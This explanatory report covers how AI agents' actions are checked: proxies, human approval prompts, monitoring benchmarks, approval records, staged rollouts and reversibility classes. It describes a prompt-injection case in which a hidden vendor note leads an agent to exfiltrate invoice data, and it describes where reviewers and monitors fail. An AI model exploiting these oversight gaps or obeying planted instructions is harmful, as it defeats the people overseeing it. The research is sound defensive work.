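Converting the total into a probability barely changed which diagnoses the verifier rated as reliable. It mainly improved calibration, which is how closely a verifier's confidence matches how often it is right. The average gap between the two fell from 22 percentage points to 4.

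Much of the improvement came from the content of the guidelines. The single-guideline method had an AUROC of 0.63 with a blank guideline, 0.76 with a short summary, and 0.86 with the full text.

Even so, 13% of the diagnoses that the best version scored highest were wrong, which is a lot if nobody else reviews them. Both agents ran on small models because the hospital data came with restrictions on using commercial ones. Three clinicians who reviewed 50 trajectories with the verifier's scores rated the verifier 4.67 out of 5 for usefulness, but the study didn't measure whether the scores improved their decisions.

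The study also compared diagnoses with the recorded disease, not with the patient's recovery. It shows that following a guideline helps predict a correct diagnosis for these diseases. It can't show that the guideline leads to good treatment, and Zhang and colleagues warn that guidelines may be flawed or outdated. An agent that carefully followed a bad guideline would get a high score.

### When a proxy can stand in for an outcome

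Medical researchers have studied proxy measures for decades, because trials that wait for patients to die or recover are slow and expensive. They call a proxy that can replace the real outcome a valid surrogate. *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes* (DeMets, Psaty and Fleming, 2020) says that a valid surrogate must be strongly correlated with the outcome, and that the treatment's effect on the surrogate must capture the treatment's whole net effect on the outcome.

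Correlation alone is not enough, because an action can also affect the outcome in ways that bypass the proxy. In the simplest case,

$$\text{total effect} = ab + d,$$

where $a$ is the action's effect on the proxy, $b$ is the proxy's effect on the outcome, and $d$ is everything the action does by other routes. Anyone who looks only at the proxy sees $ab$. If $d$ is harmful and larger than $ab$, the proxy improves while the outcome gets worse.

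A proxy can mislead even when $d$ is zero, if something else influences both the proxy and the outcome. *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work* (Chen, 2026) gives an algebraic case. To illustrate, suppose each extra hour in a shop's app makes a customer spend $1 more, but keen customers use the app more and would spend more anyway. In past data, each extra hour might then go with $2 of extra spending. If an agent's reminder adds one hour of use, a forecast based on that data predicts $2 of extra spending, but the reminder brings in only $1.

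DeMets and colleagues cite blood pressure as a validated proxy for judging drugs that lower it. To validate a proxy, researchers need to understand how the treatment works and compare its effects on the proxy and the real outcome across many completed trials. The result may not carry over to another class of drugs, because those drugs can have different side effects.

### The arrhythmia trial

People who have extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly. Some drugs suppress those beats, so doctors reasonably expected the drugs to save lives. According to DeMets and colleagues, hundreds of thousands of patients a year received them for this purpose before anyone had tested whether they reduced deaths.

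The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested it. Its *Preliminary report* (1989) describes how the researchers first gave the drugs to 2,309 patients and, for 1,727 of them, found a drug that suppressed the extra beats. Only those patients entered the main comparison, which randomly assigned them to the drug or a placebo. The proxy, suppression of extra beats, had therefore already improved for everyone in the comparison.

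| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 730 | 725 |
| Deaths from any cause | 56 (7.7%) | 22 (3.0%) |
| Deaths from arrhythmia and nonfatal cardiac arrests | 33 (4.5%) | 9 (1.2%) |

After an average of ten months, patients on these two drugs were about 2.5 times as likely to have died (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5). The researchers stopped giving the drugs.

In *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, Karakasis, Grigoriou and colleagues (2026) describe a likely reason. Flecainide slows electrical signals in the heart, and in tissue with a poor blood supply this can set off dangerous rhythms. The drug therefore suppressed the beats that doctors were counting while making a fatal arrhythmia more likely. Karakasis and colleagues accept the trial's result but argue that doctors have wrongly extended it to patients with quite different heart conditions. Evidence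 that a proxy fails, like evidence that it works, may apply only to the setting it came from.

### Short-term measures on online platforms

Short-term proxies often work better on online platforms, where companies can randomly assign customers to different versions of a product. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Most thought that changes rarely help in the short run and hurt in the long run, or the reverse. In an analysis of 200 tests at Netflix, the decision on whether to launch a change was the same after two weeks as after two months in 95% of cases.

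That figure overstates how well the forecasts picked changes to launch. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (2023), which also covers 200 Netflix tests, compares launch decisions based on early data with decisions made at two months. About 79% of the launches chosen from early data were right, and they included 65% of the changes worth launching. Overall agreement can still be high if few changes deserve a launch. If 20 of the 200 did, decisions based on early data would miss seven of them and wrongly launch three or four others, but still match the later decisions about 95% of the time.

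Some effects reverse over time. Facebook stopped using several measures of content quality to rank posts for a random group of users. After a month, the group was more active by most measures, and posts appeared on their screens about 0.4% more often. After two years, the group was less active than other users. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing replaces a well-run long-term experiment.

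A company may not notice that its proxy has failed. Chen tested this with data from an email-marketing experiment on 64,000 customers, using early signals such as website visits in place of later purchases. The estimate of the campaign's effect was off by 24.9%, but a statistical test for such problems raised a warning in only 11% of trials. When a company can observe the real outcome for some randomly chosen customers, Chen recommends using those results to correct the forecast. Li corrects a judge's scores in much the same way, using small audits of finished code.

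### What "not read for 90 days" can and cannot show

In the backup example, the proxy is the number of days since a file was last read, and the outcome is whether somebody needs the file later. The two may well be correlated, which could make the proxy useful for ordinary documents, because people use them by reading them.

But deleting a backup does harm by removing a way to recover from an emergency, and the access log doesn't measure that. The log also covers only the period before the deletion, so it can help predict which backups somebody will need but can't show what deleting them would do.

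The company could test the prediction against its own restore records. Suppose it looks up the last 40 backups that people restored and finds that nobody had read 30 of them in the 90 days before the restore request. The proposed rule would have allowed an agent to delete all 30. If the records showed few restores, that would not prove the rule safe, because the company may not yet have had the kind of failure that makes old backups necessary.

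It would be better to check for the ways a deletion could cause harm. A program can compare each backup's date with the legal period for keeping accounts, and look for an identical copy elsewhere. It can also restore a newer backup in a sandbox and compare some of its records with those in the old one. This might reveal the fault that has been corrupting every backup since the summer, although somebody would still have to judge whether a difference is damage or an ordinary update.

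## Human review

Companies often say a person approves what an agent does, but this can mean three different jobs. In the backup example, a manager might see a prompt with a single delete command and click "allow". She might read the agent's plan, or its report of what it deleted, and decide whether this is what the company wanted. Or she might have to predict whether anybody will need the backups in the next five years. People do some of these jobs much better than others, so a study of one is a poor guide to the rest.

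### Approving one action at a time

Before making auto mode the default in Claude Code, Anthropic compared human reviewers with the classifier that approves or blocks commands in that mode. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the prompt's text changed, so the dangerous command never ran.

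The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 of the 1,053 sessions, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that the testers approved, and the testers refused six that it allowed. Those counts are enough to fill in the whole table:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
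| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If every command had needed approval from both the testers and the classifier, 943 commands would have been stopped, only six more than with the classifier alone. Those six were about 5% of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. The testers would have caught about 16 if their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, so the commands that the classifier missed were probably harder for people too.

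People also refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Anthropic doesn't report whether it chose the moment of the swap at random. If it didn't, part of the decline could come from differences between testers, since those who click quickly reach the fiftieth prompt sooner.

Anthropic was testing its own product, and its article gives no figure for how often the testers or the classifier refused harmless commands in this experiment. A reviewer who refused everything would have scored 100%. The testers also worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects, so a careless click did them no harm, and they had no private knowledge of which files or jobs mattered.

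That last point matters because the commands were obviously dangerous. The classifier did much worse in the earlier studies of unclear requests, where often only the user knew the limits. This experiment didn't test whether users would catch actions that broke such limits. It is good evidence that people miss obvious dangers in a stream of prompts, but not that a classifier is more accurate than the user about what the user wants.

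Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, meaning the systems that customers depend on. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article on Anthropic's website, describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who switches out of auto mode for such work and checks each tool call by hand. A manager at another company, Garner Health, has configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Anthropic chose these customers to promote the product, yet even they don't leave the actions that are hardest to test or undo to auto mode.

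### What approval rates can show

Anthropic reports that in ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents. Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many users click through without reading. That may well be true, but the approval rate alone isn't enough to establish it, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of commands if 1% were harmful. People may also reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, a reason that doesn't apply to routine commands.

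The settings people choose are clearer evidence. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have at some point switched off permission checks or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands. It also reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off, so nobody reviews individual commands in those sessions.

Anthropic also looked at sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. In 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval, a model found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, though, and those who approve commands by hand may do riskier work.

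Developers who are careless about commands don't seem to be careless in general. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Careful code review won't necessarily catch the damage, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the finished code.

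Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents approved agents' actions without close review more often than those who knew of none, so telling people about the risks may not help much. The data are self-reported, and the sample wasn't meant to be representative.

Some tools learn from past approvals which actions to take without asking, which is risky if people gave those approvals without thinking. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, argues that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to finish rather than growing trust. If so, even many approvals are poor evidence that the user wants the next action to go ahead without a prompt.

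### What the prompt leaves out

Even an attentive reviewer can't know to refuse a harmful action if the approval prompt doesn't show the harm. Most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), this format gives reviewers the least information.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the approval prompt didn't make the action's effect clear (some reports fall into both groups). For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains to run.

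*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where even the exact details of an action aren't enough for a reviewer to spot the problem. A user asks an agent to reconcile some invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. Instructions hidden in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, `report.csv`. The agent then asks permission to send `report.csv` to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so the reviewer can spot the problem only by knowing what went into the file several steps earlier.

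They tested four approval screens on 80 volunteers, 20 for each screen. Everyone made 12 decisions, half of them about harmful requests.

| What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Also the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
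| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The last screen showed the user's restriction verbatim, with a statement that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. The statement linked to the relevant log entries, but the reviewer had to decide whether the action broke the restriction.

Most of the improvement came from showing people more facts. Whether arranging those facts helped further is uncertain. After adjustment, results with the arranged screen were 7.9 percentage points better than with the unarranged one, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. The arrangement gave no visible help when the harm depended on a chain of several steps. People approved seven of 30 such requests with each screen.

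Even with the shortest description, these volunteers refused 45% of the harmful requests, over three times the rate of Anthropic's testers. The tasks were different, but a likely reason for the gap is that reviewing was the volunteers' whole job and half the requests were harmful. Hossain and colleagues expect habit to become the main problem when harmful requests are rare, as they usually are in practice.

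### Reviewing a plan or finished work

Someone who reviews a whole plan or finished work makes fewer decisions and can spend more time on each, but may have far more to read. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes three user studies in which people missed errors when they read a list of an agent's steps. Experts can disagree even about a short piece of work, as METR found when maintainers rejected some human-written patches that their projects had already merged.

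A visual display of an agent's steps can save reviewers time. In a small test in *From Watching to Steering* (2026), people answered questions about an agent's run in 44.0 seconds on average with such a display and 99.7 seconds with the ordinary log.

Saving time can have drawbacks, however. The redesigned display in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* made people more confident, especially when they were wrong. One possible cause was the green check marks beside the requirements, which sometimes appeared next to requirements that hadn't been met. The tendency to accept an automated system's output without checking it is called automation bias. The annotators who changed their verdicts in Rosset and colleagues' study may also have shown it.

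The screen that did best in Hossain and colleagues' experiment carries the same risk, because its statement of the consequence would have to come from a program that tracks which files the agent used to make others. In a separate test, this program raised an alert at 107 of 120 harmful steps, missed seven and reported that it lacked evidence for six. The volunteers saw only correct statements, so the experiment doesn't show what people would do with a wrong one.

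### Picking out what a person should check

A reviewer can't read everything in a run that lasts for hours, so something has to select what they see. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can find the decisions a person ought to check. Its benchmark, AgentMonBench, has three sets of 100 software examples.

For the first set, SpecGAP, the researchers deleted 484 conditions from the written requirements of finished projects. The model had to find the important behaviors in the code that were now missing from the requirements. One deleted condition specified how to score unanswered questions, a choice that could reverse a ranking.

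SilentSwap changes five behaviors in each project so that the code contradicts its documentation but still passes the existing tests. For example, a program that should accept only exact answers might accept any answer with a similar meaning.

FeedbackTrace uses real coding sessions, each cut off just before the user objected to a decision. The model has to find that decision, such as a cleanup step that would delete data the user wanted to keep.

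Eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3, tried each set twice. The first time, they worked from the original code or session record. The second time, they worked from evidence that a program without a language model had grouped, for instance by placing each user request beside the agent's actions and reply, with links to the original text.

| Set | Average score, original record | Average score, organized evidence |
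|---|---|---|
| SpecGAP | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| SilentSwap | 0.41 | 0.56 |
| FeedbackTrace | 0.51 | 0.56 |

The scores run from 0 to 1 and measure how well the models located the relevant evidence. In FeedbackTrace, the score is the share of sessions where the model cited at least one of the right passages. Organizing the evidence raised all eight models' scores, but the best reached only 61%. Anyone who relied on such a model to choose what to read would often miss the relevant passage.

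The models did worse on long sessions, which are where people need the most help. For three of the models working from original session records, the average FeedbackTrace score fell from 0.67 in the shortest third of sessions to 0.42 in the longest third.

Sun and colleagues also added the method to OpenAI's Codex and tried it on five research tasks based on real problems. In one, a check of the connection to an outside service had passed only because the program reused a stored reply. In another, data reserved for testing had leaked into training and produced an apparent improvement. Codex disclosed the main problem in all five cases with the added review and in none without it.

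The five cases were selected, so they are a demonstration rather than a measurement, and all the reviewers in the benchmark were models. The results suggest what evidence to show human reviewers, but they don't show that people make better decisions with it.

### Tying an approval to what the reviewer saw

Even when a reviewer makes a good decision, the agent's action can differ from what the reviewer approved. Suppose a manager approves a list of 1,000 backups for deletion, and the agent repeats its search an hour later and deletes 1,040. The company's log records the whole deletion as approved by her, but she never saw the 40 additional backups.

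Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Guarded Commits*, propose making the approval part of the action. The agent doesn't hold the password or key needed to carry out the irreversible step. A separate program holds it, and acts only if a stored record of the approval meets four conditions:

1. The steps that the agent actually took passed through the required approval.
2. The reviewer decided under the same version of the company's rules, and with the same earlier approvals on record, as the program is now applying.
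3. The thing about to be deleted, published or merged is exactly what the reviewer approved. The program checks this with a hash, a short code computed from the content that changes if the content changes.
4. If the system is reusing an earlier decision, the circumstances match and the earlier reviewer still has the authority to approve. The system must also write a new record.

In the backup example, the hash of the longer list would not match, so the deletion would stop and go back to the manager. The record also includes the evidence she saw, so an auditor can later check whether it was enough to base her decision on.

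Bindschaedler and colleagues replayed 271,035 past decisions about code, translations and writing suggestions, and reproduced the stored hash wherever the data included the approved content. This shows that such records are workable, but the researchers didn't run the system in a live workplace. Many coding agents can also access their user's own credentials, which would let them bypass the check.

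The replay also gave some evidence on reusing approvals. For writing suggestions, the system could have skipped 72.0% of reviews because somebody had already decided on a suggestion with the same preceding text and instructions. But in about 38% of those cases, the second decision was different. For translations, a rule that skipped review of short, apparently low-risk passages gave a different result from the human decision about 63% of the time. An approval therefore doesn't always carry over to the next similar case, although a different decision isn't necessarily a better one.

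A valid record establishes what the reviewer approved, but Bindschaedler and colleagues state that it doesn't make her decision correct.

### Predicting which research ideas will work

To measure how well experts predict outcomes, researchers need ideas that people judged before anyone carried them out. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) covers 43 such ideas for research on language models, which reviewers had rated in an earlier study. Experts wrote 19 of them, and a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, generated the other 24.

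Si and colleagues randomly assigned each idea to a researcher, who spent about 100 hours on average carrying it out and wrote a short paper. Then 58 experts reviewed the results without knowing where the ideas came from, and four or five of them read each paper.

| Average score out of 10 | Before the work | After the work |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness, human ideas | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Effectiveness, AI ideas | 6.0 | 4.1 |
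| Overall, human ideas | 4.6 | 4.0 |
| Overall, AI ideas | 5.4 | 3.4 |

Before anyone carried out the ideas, reviewers rated the AI ideas significantly higher. Afterward the AI ideas scored lower, although the difference was not statistically significant when each idea was counted once. Scores fell significantly more for the AI ideas on all four measures that both studies used. Scores before and after were only weakly correlated in most cases, so the early ratings were a poor guide to which ideas would turn out well.

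The reviewers' comments help explain why. Before the work was done, they often assumed the method would succeed and judged how interesting that would be. Afterward, they could see when a method hardly beat a simple alternative or cost too much to run. They also noticed missing comparisons that they could in principle have spotted in the proposal.

The researchers who carried out the ideas had to change some details, and in six of the AI ideas they replaced a planned human evaluation with an automatic one. Excluding those six didn't change the conclusions. But the later scores are still opinions, though informed by results, and all the ideas were about ways of prompting language models.

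Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) used measured results instead of ratings in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*. They showed experts two published ideas for the same problem and asked which had done better on a set of benchmarks. Twenty-five researchers, five for each of five topics, judged 45 pairs and spent about nine minutes on each pair.

The majority of the five experts was right for 48.9% of the pairs, about the same as chance. Choosing the best expert on each topic after seeing the answers raised this to only 60.0%. The experts agreed with their group's majority 75.1% of the time, not much more than the 69% expected if all five had guessed at random.

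Wen and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs and let it search older papers. It was right on 64.4% of the pairs the experts judged and on 77% of a larger set of 1,585. Before this training, the model did no better than chance. The experts were right on 48.9% of their pairs, but with only 45 pairs the 95% interval runs from roughly 35% to 63%, so they may have had some skill that the test was too small to detect. The researchers had also chosen these 45 pairs to be difficult.

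### What happens to product ideas that pass review

Companies that run websites and apps have much larger records of this kind, from experiments that randomly assign users to the old or new version of a product. *A/B Testing Intuition Busters* (Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer, 2022) collects published estimates of how often the new version truly improved the company's main measure.

| Company or source | Success rate |
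|---|---|
| Microsoft | 33% |
| Avinash Kaushik (a writer on web analytics) | 20% |
| Bing | 15% |
| Booking.com, Google Ads and Netflix | 10% |
| Airbnb search | 8% |

The companies count successes in different ways, so Kohavi and colleagues treat these as rough figures. Low success rates also make the experiments less trustworthy. If 100 of 1,000 ideas really help, typical experiments will detect about 80 of them. But about 22 of the 900 useless ideas will also appear to help by chance, so around a fifth of the apparent successes are false.

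Spotify's *Beyond Winning* (2025) gives a similar success rate, about 12%, for the two parts of the company that run most of its experiments. Many of the changes they tested, such as updates to internal systems, were not meant to improve anything for users, and the company only wanted to know that they did no harm.

Rydberg (2026), in *42% of Spotify experiments get rolled back. That's the point*, reports that Spotify withdraws 42% of the changes it tests, although every feature had passed internal review. The article is on the website of Spotify's experimentation product, which it promotes. Some of the 42% may have done no harm, because one passage includes changes that merely failed to improve their target.

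These figures don't prove that the reviewers were overconfident. A team may sensibly test an idea that it gives a 10% chance of success if success would bring a large benefit and failure would do little harm. The figures also leave out the ideas that reviewers rejected. If only 2% of those would have succeeded, a review that passes ideas with a 10% success rate is quite informative. A company would have to test some rejected ideas to learn how often they succeed.

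Even so, the record is a strong reason not to treat approval as a forecast. If a manager approves an agent's proposal to change a refund policy, her approval may establish that the new policy is legal and fits the company's aims, but it's much weaker evidence that customers will respond as she expects.

### When an approval adds information

An approval adds information only if the reviewer is less likely to approve a harmful action than a harmless one. Suppose 1% of proposed actions are harmful. With the shortest description in Hossain and colleagues' study, people approved 55.0% of harmful requests and 91.7% of harmless ones. At those rates, about 0.6% of the approved actions would be harmful, compared with about 0.3% with the best screen.

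The tired testers in Anthropic's experiment approved about 95% of the dangerous commands. If they also approved 99% of the harmless ones (an invented figure), 0.96% of the approved actions would be harmful, barely below the 1% without review. Their approval would hardly make the actions safer, though it would still identify who was responsible, which a company may need for other reasons.

Human review is most useful when the reviewer has information that the other checks lack. For example, the user knows whether "my old jobs" includes the ones a colleague started, and a finance manager may know that an audit is due in March. Gates make far fewer errors once someone has stated such limits, so asking the user for them once may be better than asking for approval at every step.

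The reviewer also needs to see the fact that matters to the decision, and to get few enough requests that she still reads them. If a model has prepared a summary, she should be able to check it against the original record. It seems sensible for her to form her own view before reading the model's recommendation.

If the agent asked the finance manager about each of the 1,000 backups separately, she would probably approve every request. It would be more useful to show her one list, grouped by what the backups contain, and ask which groups the company must keep. She can answer that from what she knows. But she doesn't know whether a hidden fault will make an old backup necessary next year, so her approval shouldn't count as evidence that it won't.

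## Staged rollout and reversible actions

In a staged rollout, a company applies an action to a small share of cases first and widens it only if nothing goes wrong. For example, a company that can't predict how customers will respond to a new refund policy can try it on 100 of them. This tests the policy on real customers instead of in a sandbox, and the company has to wait for the result. The wait is worthwhile because most product ideas that pass review go on to fail in controlled experiments. But the first customers are exposed to any mistake, and a trial on a small group reveals only harms that are fairly common and appear fairly soon.

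### From a shadow run to full release

The most cautious way to start is a shadow run, which affects no one. The agent decides what it would do in each real case, but the company carries out someone else's decision and compares the two. Suppose a refund agent shadows the staff for 1,000 requests and disagrees with them on 60. A manager can read those 60 and find the agent's mistakes before its decisions take effect. She can't learn how customers would have reacted to the agent's decisions, because they saw only the staff's. The comparison also measures only whether the agent agrees with the staff, who may be wrong themselves.

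To learn what effects the agent's actions have, the company has to let it act on a small group first. The company also needs a randomly chosen comparison group that it treats the old way. In the arrhythmia trial, for example, doctors might have blamed the deaths on the patients' earlier heart attacks if there had been no placebo group.

A trial with small groups can't reliably detect a small difference. If 5% of customers complain under the old refund policy and 6% under the new one, a trial with 1,000 customers in each group will often miss the increase, because the difference is about as large as its standard error. Detecting it four times out of five takes roughly 8,000 customers in each group.

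If the first group does well, the company widens the rollout in steps it fixed beforehand, perhaps to 1%, 10%, 50% and then all of its customers. If the policy would drive away 2% of 100,000 customers, a full launch would lose 2,000 of them, while a first step of 1% would lose about 20, enough for an attentive company to notice and stop.

A stopping rule states in advance what would halt the rollout and who can halt it. Without one, a team that likes its idea can explain away each bad result. One case of a serious harm may be enough to stop. For something that also happens without the agent, such as complaints, the rule has to compare the rate with that of the comparison group. Frequent checks make false alarms more likely. If a company runs an ordinary 5% significance test on all the data so far after each of ten equal batches, a harmless change has about a 19% chance of failing at least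 one test. Statisticians use stricter thresholds for repeated checks to limit this risk.

### What 300 clean cases rule out

Suppose an agent handles $n$ independent cases and none goes wrong. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of such a clean run is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

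The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. After 300 clean cases, the company can rule out failure rates above about 1%, but not lower rates.

| True rate of harm | Chance that 300 cases show any harm | Cases needed for a 95% chance of seeing one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 95% | about 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 26% | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3% | about 30,000 |

An agent that takes a million actions a year and does serious harm once in 10,000 actions would harm 100 people a year, but it would pass a 300-case trial 97% of the time.

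The same bound shows how fast a rollout can safely expand. After $n$ cases without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as $3/n$, so if the next stage has $k$ times as many cases, it could bring up to about $3k$ failures. Going from 300 cases to 3,000 risks about 30 failures, and going from 300 to 600 risks about six. A company that could not tolerate 30 failures should take smaller steps.

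### Harms that staging misses

The bound assumes that any failure would be visible by the time the company decides. If only a fraction $d$ of the harm shows up by then, the bound rises to $3/(nd)$. Suppose that, of the customers who will eventually leave over a refund, one in five leaves within a month. If none of 300 customers leaves over a refund in the first month, the company can rule out only eventual departure rates above about 5%. If none of the harm appears within the month, the trial gives no information about it.

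Correlated cases also weaken the evidence. When cases come in groups of size $m$ and the outcomes within a group have correlation $\rho$, they carry roughly as much information as

$$\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. For instance, 300 deletions spread over ten computer systems, with 30 in each and a correlation of 0.5, are worth about 19 independent deletions, so a clean run rules out only rates above roughly 15%. In the extreme case, a single event such as a ransomware attack makes all the old backups necessary at once, and 300 clean deletions on ordinary days say almost nothing about that day.

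A staged rollout can't test an action that happens only once, such as selling a subsidiary or publishing a confidential file. It can also miss effects that appear only at full scale. For example, a discount offered to every customer might provoke a price war that the same discount offered to one in a hundred wouldn't. Updating the agent during the rollout also weakens the earlier evidence, since the new version may fail in new ways.

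### Utah's AI prescription renewals

In Utah, the health technology company Doctronic uses AI to renew prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days, and doctors are meant to review less as evidence accumulates. The system can't start a new drug, change a treatment or handle controlled substances. It verifies the patient's identity and latest prescription, asks about side effects, other medicines and recent changes in health, and passes doubtful cases to a doctor. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) contains the terms, which the parties signed in October 2025.

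| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every decision, before the pharmacy receives the renewal |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every decision, after the renewal has gone out |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5% to 10% of renewals each month |

The doctor can block a bad renewal in phase one, but in phase two she can only discover it afterward, perhaps once the patient has taken the first tablets. If all 250 renewals in phase one were sound, and the doctors would have caught any that weren't, the state could rule out a bad-renewal rate above about 1.2%. If all 1,250 renewals across both phases were sound, that bound would fall to about 0.24%. A harm that occurs in 1 in 10,000 renewals would have only a 12% chance of appearing in those two phases.

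The agreement lists performance measures, such as how often doctors agree with the AI and how often pharmacists ask for a doctor, but sets no pass marks. A later agreement with another company, Legion Health, sets them. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, doctors must agree with Legion's system on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000. A system that disagreed with doctors on four of the first 250 requests would pass the first stage, although its long-run disagreement rate could be nearly 4%.

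The state has since tightened Doctronic's terms. According to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medications now needs its own 250 prescriptions and the state's approval before it can move to phase two. Under the original rule, 250 easy renewals of allergy tablets could in principle have ended prior review for blood thinners. The office also removed two drugs from the list, including flecainide, which the arrhythmia trial had tested. Missing a benchmark stops the move to the next phase, and the office requires more evidence where a mistake would be more harmful or harder to undo.

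Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the pilot's first five months. Of every 100 requests, the AI recommended renewing about 72. The first doctor agreed with about 66 of those and wanted more information on the other six. After a second doctor reviewed those six, about two remained that neither doctor had found appropriate. The AI referred the other 28 or so requests to a doctor, and the doctors considered about nine of those referrals overly cautious.

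Doctronic's headline agreement rate is 91% after one doctor and 97% after two. The second figure is biased upward because the second doctor saw only the disagreements and so could only raise the rate. A second review of a random sample of the renewals on which the AI and the first doctor agreed might have found some mistakes. The sample was also small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, who based their judgments on information the AI had gathered. The state has begun an independent review. Seven months into the partnership, the pilot was still in phase one.

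In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked for the pilot's immediate suspension, warning that patients who keep renewing prescriptions without a proper assessment "may remain on outdated or suboptimal therapy for months or years". State officials refused on the grounds that a doctor was still approving every renewal, and added that they could change or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation*, 2026).

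The officials' answer holds for phase one, but the board is concerned about delayed harm, which staged review is poorly suited to catch. A doctor who agrees with a renewal is saying that it looks appropriate today. The regulatory agreement doesn't call for a comparison group of patients who renew in the usual way, so even a rise in illness a year later would be hard to interpret. About three months after launch, the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic's own analyses of the disputed cases found minor to moderate risk at most. The office had no robust evidence of benefit yet, because it had left most outcome measures for the later phases.

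### Five classes of reversibility

Stopping a rollout protects the next patient or customer but does not help those the rollout has already affected. The harm from a failed stage depends on how much of its effect someone can undo.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts agents' tools into five classes and suggests a rule for each. It covers 536 tools from 20 tool servers, the programs agents use to reach files, databases and other services.

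| Class | What it means | Suggested rule | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | The tool changes nothing outside the agent | Act | 333 |
| R1, restorable | The agent can put back the exact earlier state | Act, then notify | 31 |
| R2, compensable | A further action reaches an acceptable state at a limited, known cost | Ask, or use an approved budget | 18 |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Ask every time | 39 |
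| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall the effect or make up for it | Never act alone | 115 |

An action belongs in R1 only if someone has recorded the earlier state in full, the agent has the authority to restore it, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. A log of who deleted a file meets the first condition only if it also holds the file's contents. The third condition is needed because restoring a backup doesn't undo a disclosure.

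Waghmare and Sufi classify 115 of the 203 tools that change something, or 57%, as irreversible. This is consistent with Anthropic's estimate that 0.8% of tool calls are irreversible, because a list of tools doesn't show how often agents use each one. The labels are drafts that the researchers made with AI help. When Sufi reviewed 148 of them, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions in batches, only 75 of the new labels matched the originals, and 67 of the others were stricter. Many of the differences depended on assumptions, such as whether an outsider might see the change.

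The researchers tested a gate based on these classes by replaying 2,158 recorded runs by agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In some runs, an attacker had planted instructions in the material the agent read. The researchers could link a successful attack to a particular action in 29 runs. A simple rule that requires approval whenever a tool writes something would have stopped 18 of those actions. The new gate would have stopped all 29 and added only nine approval requests across 1,209 harmless runs.

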